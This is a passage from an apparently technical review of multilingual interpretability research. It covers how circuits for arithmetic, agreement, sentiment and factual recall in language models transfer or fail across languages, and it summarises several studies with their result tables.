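k can be any number except 0, and d can be any number. With 113 numbers, this allows 112 × 113 = 12,656 relabellings, and no answer keeps the same label in all of them.

Other operations rule some of these out. In subtraction, any number minus itself is 0, so 0 has to stay 0, but the other answers can still change places. The maximum of two numbers depends on their ordinary order, so every number has to stay the same. In the small example, the maximum of 2 and 3 is 3, but doubling would change the inputs to 4 and 1 and the answer to 1, when the correct maximum is 4.

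Riemenschneider and Frank predicted that a number would have a similar representation in both languages only if the training tasks fixed its identity. They trained 20 models on each combination of tasks and calculated the cosine between the two languages' representations of the same answer. They also tested transfer. They trained a classifier in one language to detect whether an answer was 0, or whether it was 1, and applied it to the other language, where guessing would score 50%:

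| Training tasks | Answers fixed | Cosine: 0 | Cosine: other answers | Transfer: "Is it 0?" | Transfer: "Is it 1?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, learned twice | None | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and maximum | All | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

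The results closely match the prediction. Learning addition a second time made almost no difference, so extra training alone doesn't align the languages. Learning subtraction, a new operation, aligned only the number that subtraction fixes. In a further test, each language used the same weights for a number as an input and as an answer, which removed the shift d from addition. This fixes 0 without any new task, and 0 then usually aligned too.

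The models trained on addition alone matter most for research on circuits. They used nearly the same part of the residual stream for answers in both languages, with an overlap of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for separately trained models. The model also depended on this part, since removing the directions found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by almost 99 percentage points. Yet the same number had unrelated representations in the two languages. Two languages can therefore share components, and even the directions those components write along, without sharing the signals for particular meanings.

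Fixing a number's identity makes alignment possible but doesn't guarantee it. Alignment was incomplete even in the models that learned the maximum. When they read a problem in one language, the highest-scoring number in the other language was right only 12.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. The cosine of 0.84 also varied considerably between models.

Real languages contain far more relations than arithmetic does, but many of them appear rarely or inconsistently in a model's training data. Riemenschneider and Frank expect rare words and languages with little training text to align less reliably. They claim only that relations can align languages without shared words and translations, not that relations replace them.

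The same reasoning applies to grammatical number. Agreement alone doesn't show which Spanish forms correspond to English plurals, because if "singular" and "plural" changed places in every Spanish noun and verb, each subject would still match its verb. Yet the English number direction in Gemma 2B pushed Spanish verbs toward the correct number, so the model must have had other evidence. That evidence could have come from numerals such as "dos", subjects joined by "y" ("and"), translations, or the fact that singular forms are more common. Researchers could test this by training small models on two artificial languages that have agreement but no such clues, then training others with numerals added to both languages. If the explanation is right, the two languages' number signals should point in unrelated or even opposite directions in many of the models trained without numerals, and line up when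 numerals are included.

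## Testing a circuit in a language it was not found in

Researchers usually find a circuit with one narrow set of sentences, then describe it as the way the model does the task. Running the circuit in another language tests how general that description is. Translation changes most of the surface of a prompt:

| What changes | Example | Possible effect on a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | "executive" becomes "ejecutivo" | Early components may recognise only the English word |
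| Tokens per word | A tokenizer may keep "know" whole but split "conoces" into "con" and "oces" | Information about one word may sit at several positions |
| Word order | German puts the verb at the end of a relative clause | Heads that rely on distance may attend to the wrong word |
| Morphology | Spanish marks number on the article as well as the noun | The model may learn the subject's number earlier |

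When a circuit is tested in a second language, the rule that links the prompt to the right answer should stay the same. In indirect object identification (IOI), the answer is still the name that occurs only once. In subject–verb agreement, the rule carries over from English to Spanish, because the verb changes in both languages when the subject changes from "he" to "they". Swedish verbs don't change with the subject, so a failure there wouldn't be evidence against a circuit that selects verb forms.

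Translation also changes several things at once, so when a circuit fails in the new language, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure. They can partly separate these changes within English, for example by changing only the word order, or by replacing common words with rare ones that the tokenizer splits.

### Three possible outcomes

| Full model in the new language | Circuit alone | Conclusion |
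|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The circuit is sufficient in both languages |
| Succeeds | Fails | The model needs something outside the circuit in the new language |
| Fails | Succeeds or fails | No conclusion about how general the circuit is |

Even if a circuit can perform the task on its own in the new language, the model may not normally use it there. Researchers can check by removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If performance falls sharply, the model depends on the circuit in that language too.

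When the full model succeeds in the new language but the circuit alone fails, the missing part could be a whole second circuit or a single neuron. An English agreement circuit in Gemma 2B, for instance, might lack only the neuron that promotes Romance plural verbs. Adding components from the Spanish circuit a few at a time would distinguish these cases. If one or two late neurons restored performance, most of the mechanism would be shared.

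If the full model fails at the task, there is no successful behaviour to explain. Faithfulness also becomes unstable, because its denominator is the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one. For example, if the logit difference is 0.2 for the full model, 0.1 with everything ablated and 0.4 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1) = 3, even though its logit difference only slightly favours the right answer.

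### Running the test in both directions

For English and Spanish, a direct test would work like this:

1. Write matching prompts in both languages, each with a corrupted version, and check that the full model can do the task in both.
2. Find a circuit of the same size in each language, and measure its faithfulness on new prompts in that language.
3. Run the model on Spanish prompts with only the English circuit intact, and divide its faithfulness by that of the Spanish circuit.
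4. Repeat step 3 with random circuits of the same size and with an English circuit for an unrelated task.
5. Swap the languages.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* points out that faithfulness rises as a circuit grows, so the circuits need to be the same size. An English circuit that contained nearly the whole model would pass a faithfulness test in any language.

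The replacement values in step 3 can also affect the result. When *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* runs one task with another task's circuit, it takes the values for every connection outside that circuit from a corrupted prompt for the task under test. Here, that would be a corrupted Spanish prompt. English values would add English content to a Spanish run, which could make a good circuit fail.

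These invented faithfulness scores show why the test should run both ways:

| | English prompts | Spanish prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English circuit | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Spanish circuit | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On English prompts, the Spanish circuit scores 94% as high as the English circuit (0.80 vs. 0.85), but on Spanish prompts, the English circuit scores only 60% as high as the Spanish circuit (0.51 vs. 0.85). The Spanish circuit may contain everything needed for the task in English, plus some parts needed only in Spanish.

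The main studies of indirect object identification (IOI) and agreement across languages don't report testing a circuit in a language it was not found in. The closest work is by Ferrando and Costa-jussà and by Boguraev and colleagues. Both teams used a direction from one language to change answers in another, but neither tested a whole circuit this way.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that relatively little research tests whether what is found in one language keeps its causal role in others. It looked for sparse-autoencoder features involved in translation, in four settings that combined English, Chinese and Japanese. In Gemma 2, each setting yielded between 42 and 83 features, but only 22 appeared in all four. In Gemma 3, each yielded between 45 and 206, and again 22 appeared in all four. As the title suggests, finding the same feature in every setting doesn't establish that it has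 the same effect in each.

### A sentiment circuit in Indonesian and four related languages

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) ran the test in one direction and on a different task, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to label short texts as positive, negative or neutral. They found a circuit with Indonesian texts, then tested it in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau.

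The circuit contained about 63 of the model's 512 attention heads. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over Indonesian texts and left the MLPs intact. In a second test, they removed only the circuit. As a control, they repeated both tests with the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

They published the results as percentages of the full model's accuracy. These correspond to roughly the following numbers of right answers per 100 texts, averaged over four runs:

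| Language | Full model | Only circuit heads | Only random heads | Circuit heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71 | 58 | 31 | 34 | 61 |
| Acehnese | 58 | 51 | 35 | 36 | 48 |
| Javanese | 60 | 50 | 34 | 34 | 48 |
| Minangkabau | 58 | 53 | 36 | 38 | 49 |
| Buginese | 49 | 50 | 43 | 41 | 48 |

Guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time. In Acehnese, Javanese and Minangkabau, the Indonesian circuit kept most of the full model's accuracy, while random heads did little better than guessing. Removing the circuit lowered accuracy in these languages to near the guessing level, but removing random heads did not.

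Buginese has the highest published faithfulness, 102.55%, but is the least informative case. The full model got only 49 right and random heads alone got 43, so the circuit had little performance to preserve. When the model wrote out its answers for a separate set of Buginese texts, its accuracy was 39%. Buginese is therefore close to a case where the full model fails.

The evidence that the circuit is sufficient depends on how the researchers ablated the other heads. When they replaced those heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages, the circuit alone kept 57% of the full model's accuracy across the five languages, compared with 55% for random heads. Removing the circuit still caused a larger loss than removing random heads (35% against 19%). The evidence that the model needs these heads in the other languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are enough by themselves.

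The test was also fairly easy in some ways. All five languages are Austronesian, and the instructions and the three answer words were always in English, so the test didn't cover producing answers in a new language. Nur'aini and colleagues searched for the sentiment circuit only in Indonesian, so their results don't show whether a circuit found in Javanese would work in Indonesian.

They also used English sentences to look for circuits for a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In both models they tried, removing these circuits did more damage than removing the control heads. However, faithfulness was lower than for sentiment, and they conclude that the heads are important but can't do this task alone.

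### How often circuits transfer within English

Even a small change to an English prompt can make a circuit fail. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, all in English. The IOI variants, for example, changed the number of people from two to three, made the sentence passive, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

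For each variant, they found a circuit consisting of the top 5% of connections and ran it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. The table gives the number of pairs of variants, across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
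|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

With the two directions counted separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded (63%). For IOI, only 20 of 42 did (48%). If an English IOI circuit failed in Chinese, that would not be strong evidence of a separate Chinese mechanism, because the circuit might also fail on another English version of the task.

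Some failures were large. In one set of prompts, the model read a list of eight objects in boxes and had to name the object in one of them. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Other failures may be small, because any shortfall greater than noise counts as a failure. Rai and colleagues estimated that noise by resampling the test prompts. They did not repeat the circuit search, which can produce different circuits on different runs, so the 63% may be somewhat too low.

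Overlap predicted transfer poorly, as Hanna and colleagues had found for different tasks. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

A useful baseline for Spanish would be a set of English rewrites that change word order and sentence length about as much as translation does. If the original English circuit averaged 0.70 on these rewrites and 0.65 in Spanish, the language itself would make little difference. If it averaged only 0.20 in Spanish, the changes in word order and length would not be enough to explain the drop.

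Rai and colleagues also found a problem with searching for one circuit in a mixed dataset. In Llama, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit found with equal numbers of prompts from both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Only 28% of this mixed circuit's connections appeared in both of the separate circuits, while 70% appeared in just one, so the search had largely combined two different mechanisms. A circuit found with a mixture of English and Spanish prompts could work well in both languages even if they don't share a mechanism, so researchers need to search in each language separately.

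### Triangulation

*Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, proposes a formal rule called triangulation for accepting or rejecting a circuit. The rule requires a "reference family", a group of prompts that differ in form but preserve the property under study. For grammatical number, a family might contain English sentences, paraphrases of them and Spanish translations. Swedish translations wouldn't belong in a family for subject-verb agreement, because Swedish verbs don't change form to match their subjects.

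An automated search proposes the circuit, which must then meet two conditions:

- For any given internal state of the circuit, the task score has the same distribution throughout the family.
- Changing the circuit's internal state moves the score in the same direction throughout the family, and by a large enough amount.

Suppose that an agreement circuit passes on a number signal of +5 for plural subjects and −5 for singular ones, and that the score is the logit difference between the plural and singular verbs. The results for plural subjects might look like this:

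| Prompts | Average score when the signal is +5 | Change when researchers reverse the signal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| English paraphrases | 3.0 | −5.9 |
| Spanish | 3.0 | −5.8 |
| French | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The first three sets are consistent with both conditions. French meets neither, because the same signal accompanies a much lower score and reversing it has little effect. Something outside the circuit must largely determine the French verb.

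The first condition may be too strict for comparing languages. If plural verbs were more common than singular ones in the model's Spanish training text, every Spanish score might be 1 point higher. Reversing the signal could still change the score by −6, as in English, but the circuit would fail the first condition despite doing the same job. The condition can also be too easy to meet. A model's complete internal state determines its score in any language, so a "circuit" containing the whole model would always pass. The condition is therefore informative only for small circuits.

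Triangulation checks more than faithfulness alone, since a circuit could have a faithfulness score of 0.85 in two languages and still respond differently to the same intervention in each. But the paper's abstract only proposes the test and reports no results, so it is not yet clear how many circuits would pass.

### Similar features that are not interchangeable

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether similar features in two languages can replace each other. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each solved school maths problems step by step in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

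The researchers trained sparse autoencoders that described each residual-stream vector with at most 128 active features. In Gemma-3-4B, 87–96% of these features were active in both languages of a pair when the model solved the same problem, compared with 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In two Qwen3 models, the share rose from 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the last.

A feature can be active in both languages but at different strengths. A feature with a value of 2 in German and 6 in English counts as shared, but giving the German run the English value would triple it. Bogdanov and Huang swapped the values of all the shared features and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at the end of its reasoning. In layer 15 of Gemma, where 96.5% of the features were shared, the swap changed the most probable next token 63% of the time, though the new token wasn't necessarily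 wrong. Because this swap affected more than 120 features at once, the main measure was disruption per feature.

They then trained a second set of autoencoders, called GI-SAEs, with an added incentive to describe solutions to the same problem similarly in every language. Similarity here is CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of vectors on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Average gain in similarity | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
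|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but its features became more interchangeable in fewer than half of the layers. In Gemma, swaps became more disruptive in every layer. The models were the same with both sets of autoencoders, so the added similarity came from how the GI-SAEs represented them. Similar features are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless they can also be swapped without much disruption.

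The evidence that language caused the disruption is weaker. Each model produced only one solution per problem in each language, so Bogdanov and Huang couldn't check whether features are interchangeable even between two differently worded English solutions. They also matched tokens by counting back from the end of the reasoning, which could have paired different steps of a calculation. The most consistently shared features marked things like sentence endings and phrases that introduce the answer, rather than the arithmetic.

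Still, some information about the problem seems to carry over between languages. In 12 of 14 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language were less disruptive than values from a different problem.

### Neat tokens and right answers

Researchers usually discard many of their prompts before running any of these tests, and the remaining prompts can make languages look more or less alike than they are.

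Researchers often keep only words that the tokenizer handles conveniently, because patching is much simpler when two prompts have the same number of tokens and the answer is one token. Rai and colleagues, for example, tested addition only in Llama because they found that the other two tokenizers split most two- and three-digit numbers. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, so this filter favours words that the model has seen often. In a language with little training text, few words may pass, and those may be unusual.

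With one tokenizer, Gidi and colleagues' verb filter accepts both single-token forms, such as the Spanish "como" ("I eat") and "comes" ("you eat"), and forms split into a stem and an ending, such as "met" + "o". The model has to predict the whole verb for "como" but only the ending for "meto". The mix of these two tasks can vary between languages and tokenizers, which could make the circuits look different even if agreement works the same way.

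The other common filter keeps only prompts the model gets right. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain successful behaviour, but it can change how much sharing there appears to be. Suppose a model handles 60 of 100 verbs in some language with a circuit it also uses for English, and the other 40 with a separate circuit. If it gets 90% of the first group right and 30% of the second, the filter keeps 54 verbs from the first and 12 from the second. The shared circuit then appears to handle 54 / 66 = 82% of the verbs instead of 60%. If the separate circuit were more reliable, the filter would make sharing look rarer than it is.

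The effect grows when a model must answer a prompt correctly in several languages. A model that solved 80% of problems in each of six languages, with independent errors, would solve 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% in all six. Bogdanov and Huang required success in all six languages and kept 60 to 202 of their 250 problems, depending on the model. Their results may therefore apply mainly to easier problems, where the models' reasoning could be more alike across languages.

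Filters can also remove entire languages. Gidi and colleagues lost five: Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh. Irish and Welsh were the only two on the list that normally put the verb before its subject, so the final comparison left out the languages that would have best tested the effect of word order.

Researchers can check for these biases by running the same circuit on the discarded prompts. For answers of several tokens, they can add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens instead of scoring only the last one. For prompts the model gets wrong, they can measure whether the circuit still moves the logit difference towards the right answer. Nur'aini and colleagues used only correctly labelled Indonesian texts to find their circuit, but they avoided part of the problem by scoring it in the other languages on texts the full model got wrong as well as those it got right.

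## Why a shared circuit can work in one language and fail in another

A model can use the same components for a task in two languages and still make more mistakes in one of them. Suppose that it has one shared set of components for recalling capital cities, and that someone asks it in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Even if it knows the answer, it could fail in three ways:

| Fault | Example | What should help |
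|---|---|---|
| Weak input | The Chinese word for "Canada" barely activates the shared components | Strengthening the signal |
| Wrong routing | An attention head passes on "Australia" instead of "Canada" | Changing where the head attends |
| Loss in conversion | The middle layers contain "Ottawa", but the last layers produce the Chinese word for "Toronto" | Correcting or bypassing the last layers |

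Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, estimated how often the third fault occurs. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages, and it gave the right answer only 21.3% of the time. They used the logit lens to see which words ranked highest in the middle layers when the model was wrong. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer was the top word in English at around layer 21, but the model didn't translate it correctly into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right answer didn't reach the top in either language.

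This larger group could include errors caused by weak input or wrong routing, as well as errors on facts the model hasn't learned in any language. Some may be conversion errors, because the logit lens can miss an answer that the model represents in a form unlike any English word.

### Input that is too weak

A small loss in the signal from the early layers can become a proportionally larger loss in a later feature. Suppose that a shared feature for Canada has the value ReLU(s − 2), where s is the strength of that signal. If the English word gives s = 5, the feature's value is 3. If the Arabic word gives s = 3, the value is 1. The signal is 40% weaker in Arabic, but the feature is 67% weaker. A competing feature with a value of 2 in both languages would then be weaker than the Canada feature in English but stronger than it in Arabic.

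Splitting a word into many tokens could weaken its signal, because the model has to combine the pieces before it can recognise the word. Harrasse and colleagues argue that this happened in the small multilingual models they trained. Their tokenizer often broke Arabic words into short fragments, even though they had built it from equal amounts of text in each language. Layers up to layer 3 had to reassemble the words, and the connections to the most important groups of features were weaker.

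The evidence for this is thin. It comes from about 40 example circuits, and Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare different tokenizers. Tokenizers also tend to split rare words, so the model may respond weakly to split words because they are rare rather than because they are split. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features in the last layers changed most, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in producing the language rather than reading it. A better test would be to train two models on the same Arabic text, one with a tokenizer that keeps most words whole.

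Lu and colleagues have more direct evidence that shared components can respond too weakly. To complete "The main religion in Thailand is", a model first has to bring information about the relation ("religion") to the last position. In layer 16, the relation was the top word at that position for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages. It arrived at about the same layers in both groups, which fits a single mechanism that works less reliably outside English. But the researchers looked for English words, so they may have missed cases where the relation arrived in another form.

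Putting five solved examples in the prompt brought the non-English rates closer to the English ones. Five examples can hardly supply the missing facts, so the model probably already stored some of the answers it had failed to retrieve.

A much smaller experiment on Gemma 2 2B appears in a forum post, *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*. Its author took the features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the invented name "Michael Batkin", and added them while the model read the Batkin prompt. The author then did the same with Arabic prompts:

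| Strength of the added features | English: probability of "basketball" | Arabic: probability of "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 18.7% |
| Normal | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Double | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The author concludes that the Arabic circuit works only within a narrower range. But the Arabic word for "ball" begins the names of both basketball and football, so that word alone doesn't show whether the model identified Jordan's sport. The Arabic experiment covered only three famous names, and doubling the signal's strength didn't cause a collapse for one of them, the Eiffel Tower. In English, removing Jordan's features lowered the probability of "basketball" by about as much as removing random features did (30 points versus 29). The experiment also tests what happens when a signal is too strong, not whether it is normally too weak.

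The Eiffel Tower example shows a different problem, since strengthening a signal doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong fact. In Arabic, the model's top answer for the tower's location was Dubai, and adding its Eiffel Tower features to a prompt about an invented tower made "Dubai" a more likely answer there as well.

Weak separation between harmful and harmless requests may also affect refusals. Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) that the direction governing whether a model refuses a request is largely shared across languages, but the two kinds of request are less clearly separated outside English.

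### Information sent the wrong way

Two-step questions give routing more chances to go wrong. To name the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country, a model has to get from her name to the United States, and from there to Washington. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied such questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in English, Japanese, Chinese, Arabic, Polish, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Italian.

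To find the circuit, they compared runs that led to the right answer with runs that didn't. They scored every neuron and attention head with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out:

attribution = (activation in the right run − activation in the wrong run) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the recovery score rises with the component's activation. If a neuron's activation is 0.8 in the right run and 0.2 in the wrong one, and the gradient is 0.5, its attribution is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so the method is much faster than patching them one at a time. The researchers then scored the components that feed into the most important ones, working back towards the prompt.

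Many of the important neurons were the same across languages. For example, one neuron in layer 21 responded to mentions of the United States, and one in layer 24 promoted "Washington" in both English and Chinese. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Removing the top 40 heads cut accuracy from 87% to almost 0 on the questions used for this test, while removing random heads made little difference.

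In the Anna Faris question, one shared head picked up information from the neurons for America when the prompt was in English, but from those for Canada when it was in Italian. The model then answered the Italian prompt with "Toronto". Strengthening the America neurons and suppressing the Canada ones changed that answer to "Washington".

The later steps evidently work in Italian once the right country is active. But the intervention bypasses the head, so it doesn't prove that the head caused the error. Wrong routing also can't fully explain the error, because the capital of Canada is Ottawa, not Toronto. We can't tell from a single question how many errors begin this way.

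Sun and colleagues also tried to repair the routing by fine-tuning only the important heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Weights trained | Japanese | English | Average of the other six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| Top 40 heads | 20.3 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Bottom 100 heads | 17.1 | 26.7 | 16.2 |
| Whole model | 22.4 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

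Across all eight languages, training the top 40 heads raised average accuracy from 15.34% to 18.64%. It lowered the model's average score on general tests by only 0.85 points, compared with 24.58 points for training the whole model.

However, training the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised average accuracy to 17.58%, about two-thirds of the same gain. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing the right heads, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the lowest-ranked group was larger. English also improved more than any other language except Japanese, and its lead over the six other languages grew from 8.1 to 10.5 points. Repairing heads that fail mainly in weaker languages should have reduced that lead. The training may partly have made the model better at two-step questions in general.

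In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) took more care to rule out missing knowledge as the reason for wrong answers. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept only two-step questions for which the model could answer both steps separately in that language. Llama still got only 35% right in English and 30–35% in the other languages, while Qwen got 41% in English and 25–33% in the others. The questions differed between languages, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but combining two known facts is clearly hard even in English.

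Kim and colleagues found a general pool of heads that help carry the intermediate answer, such as the country, in all five languages, and a separate pool for each language. The language-specific pools hardly overlapped, with an average Jaccard index of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. But the researchers had excluded the general heads before choosing these pools, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the languages' full circuits are almost entirely different.

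They then took questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language, and increased the output of the general heads by 25%, 50% or 100%. In the best case, this corrected 51.7% of the errors. If the heads had been carrying information about the wrong country, a stronger output should have reinforced the error. In the corrected cases, it therefore seems more likely that these routing heads sent the right information too weakly than that they sent the wrong information.

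### An answer lost in conversion

Wang, Adel and colleagues (*Lost in Multilinguality*, 2025) studied what happens after a model retrieves a fact. They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, with questions such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They checked the whole answer, not just its first token, because a wrong answer can begin like the right one. For instance, BLOOM placed a mountain in South America instead of Antarctica, and the Chinese names of the two continents start with the same token.

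When Llama-2 answered correctly, the right word began to rise in the ranking at around layer 12, both in English and in the question's language. From layer 28 of 32, the English word fell while the other kept rising. BLOOM showed the same pattern, but the two words separated at layer 19 of 24.

In the middle layers, the residual streams for the same question in two languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. That alone would be weak evidence of a shared representation, because all the questions end in much the same words, so Wang, Adel and colleagues also compared different questions across languages. Questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, became less similar at around layer 9. Questions about the capitals of different countries separated a few layers later. The remaining similarity depended on the particular fact.

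When the models were wrong, the right answer also rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 had "Ottawa" as its top English word, then answered "Toronto". The same kind of error might explain why Qwen's Italian answer about Anna Faris was "Toronto", although Sun and colleagues did not test this.

To avoid such errors, Wang, Adel and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear shortcut:

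final state ≈ W × (state at layer n) + b

They estimated one matrix W and one vector b per language from facts that the model already got right, using 25 facts for each type of relation. The shortcut started at layer 30 in Llama-2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. The average percentages of right answers were:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1 | 51.7 |
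| Fine-tuning | 72.3 | 31.7 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9 | 28.0 |

The shortcut added no facts but still helped, so the last layers must sometimes spoil a recoverable answer. However, it reduced errors by only about 16% in Llama-2 and 15% in BLOOM. Some of the remaining errors may arise earlier in the conversion, since Llama-2 starts to switch languages two layers before the shortcut begins.

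Wang, Adel and colleagues call conversion the main point of failure, whereas Lu and colleagues attribute only 21.7% of errors to it. This may be largely because they studied different errors. Wang, Adel and colleagues focused on facts that the model got right in English, which excludes most facts it didn't know. They also averaged the rankings over many errors, which doesn't show how many errors follow the pattern.

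A model can fail to convert an answer into the target language even when it is able to translate the word. When Lu and colleagues explicitly asked Llama-3.2-3B to translate the answers, it got 56% right. The model used mainly the MLPs in layers 22–27 to produce the final word for both translation and factual recall, but the neurons' activations in the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5.

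Lu and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the average residual stream for recall prompts from that for translation prompts, then added it at layer 21 while the model recalled facts. The share of correct English answers that the model converted correctly into the target language rose from 40% to 68%. The same vector worked for all the languages, with larger gains in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in French and Spanish. This suggests that the model had the components for producing each language, but that recall prompts didn't activate them well enough. Adding this vector and a second one that strengthened the recall stage raised accuracy by 19 points on average.

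### Predicting errors from the circuit

If a model tends to fail when it doesn't engage a shared circuit, researchers could use the circuit to predict its errors. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested this on addition and subtraction in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026). They wrote 2,000 problems in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 =") and number words in English, Spanish and Italian.

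In each of 13 models, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for problems in digits. For each problem in words, they then added up these units' attributions and called the total the problem's loading on the digit circuit. They based the attributions on the model's own answers to a problem and to a version with plus and minus swapped, so they didn't need to know the right answers.

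| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Correlation of loading with success, across problems (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The overlaps are small, but two random sets of 1% would have an overlap of only about 0.005. The correlations across models are harder to interpret, because a more capable model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap for other reasons. The predictions for single problems avoid this issue because they compare problems within one model, but they could still partly reflect how hard a problem is, if easier problems engage the circuit more.

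The model almost never solved problems that hardly engaged the digit circuit. It was more likely to solve problems that did engage the circuit, but it still often failed. This is what one would expect if the shared components are necessary but other steps, such as converting the answer, can also go wrong.

De Varda and colleagues checked the result by patching the digit circuit's activations. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch had a larger effect on problems the model got right. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from any of the four formats could also predict success in the others, provided that the researchers found it using problems the model mostly solved. For example, the Spanish circuit helped predict which Italian problems the model would get right.

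For other languages, this suggests finding a circuit in a language where the model performs well and using it to flag likely errors in one where it performs badly. Gidi and colleagues found that accuracy poorly predicts how similar two languages' agreement circuits are, but they measured similarity only on prompts that the model got right, so they couldn't test whether the model engages the circuit less when it fails.

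The model's uncertainty about its next token may be a simpler and more useful warning sign in practice than loading. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 20.4% of the variation in success on Spanish problems, compared with 5.3% for loading. In English, the two were almost equal. Loading still added some information in every language. However, all three languages use the Latin alphabet, and the method covers only MLP units at the last position, so it can't show whether an attention head sent the wrong number there.
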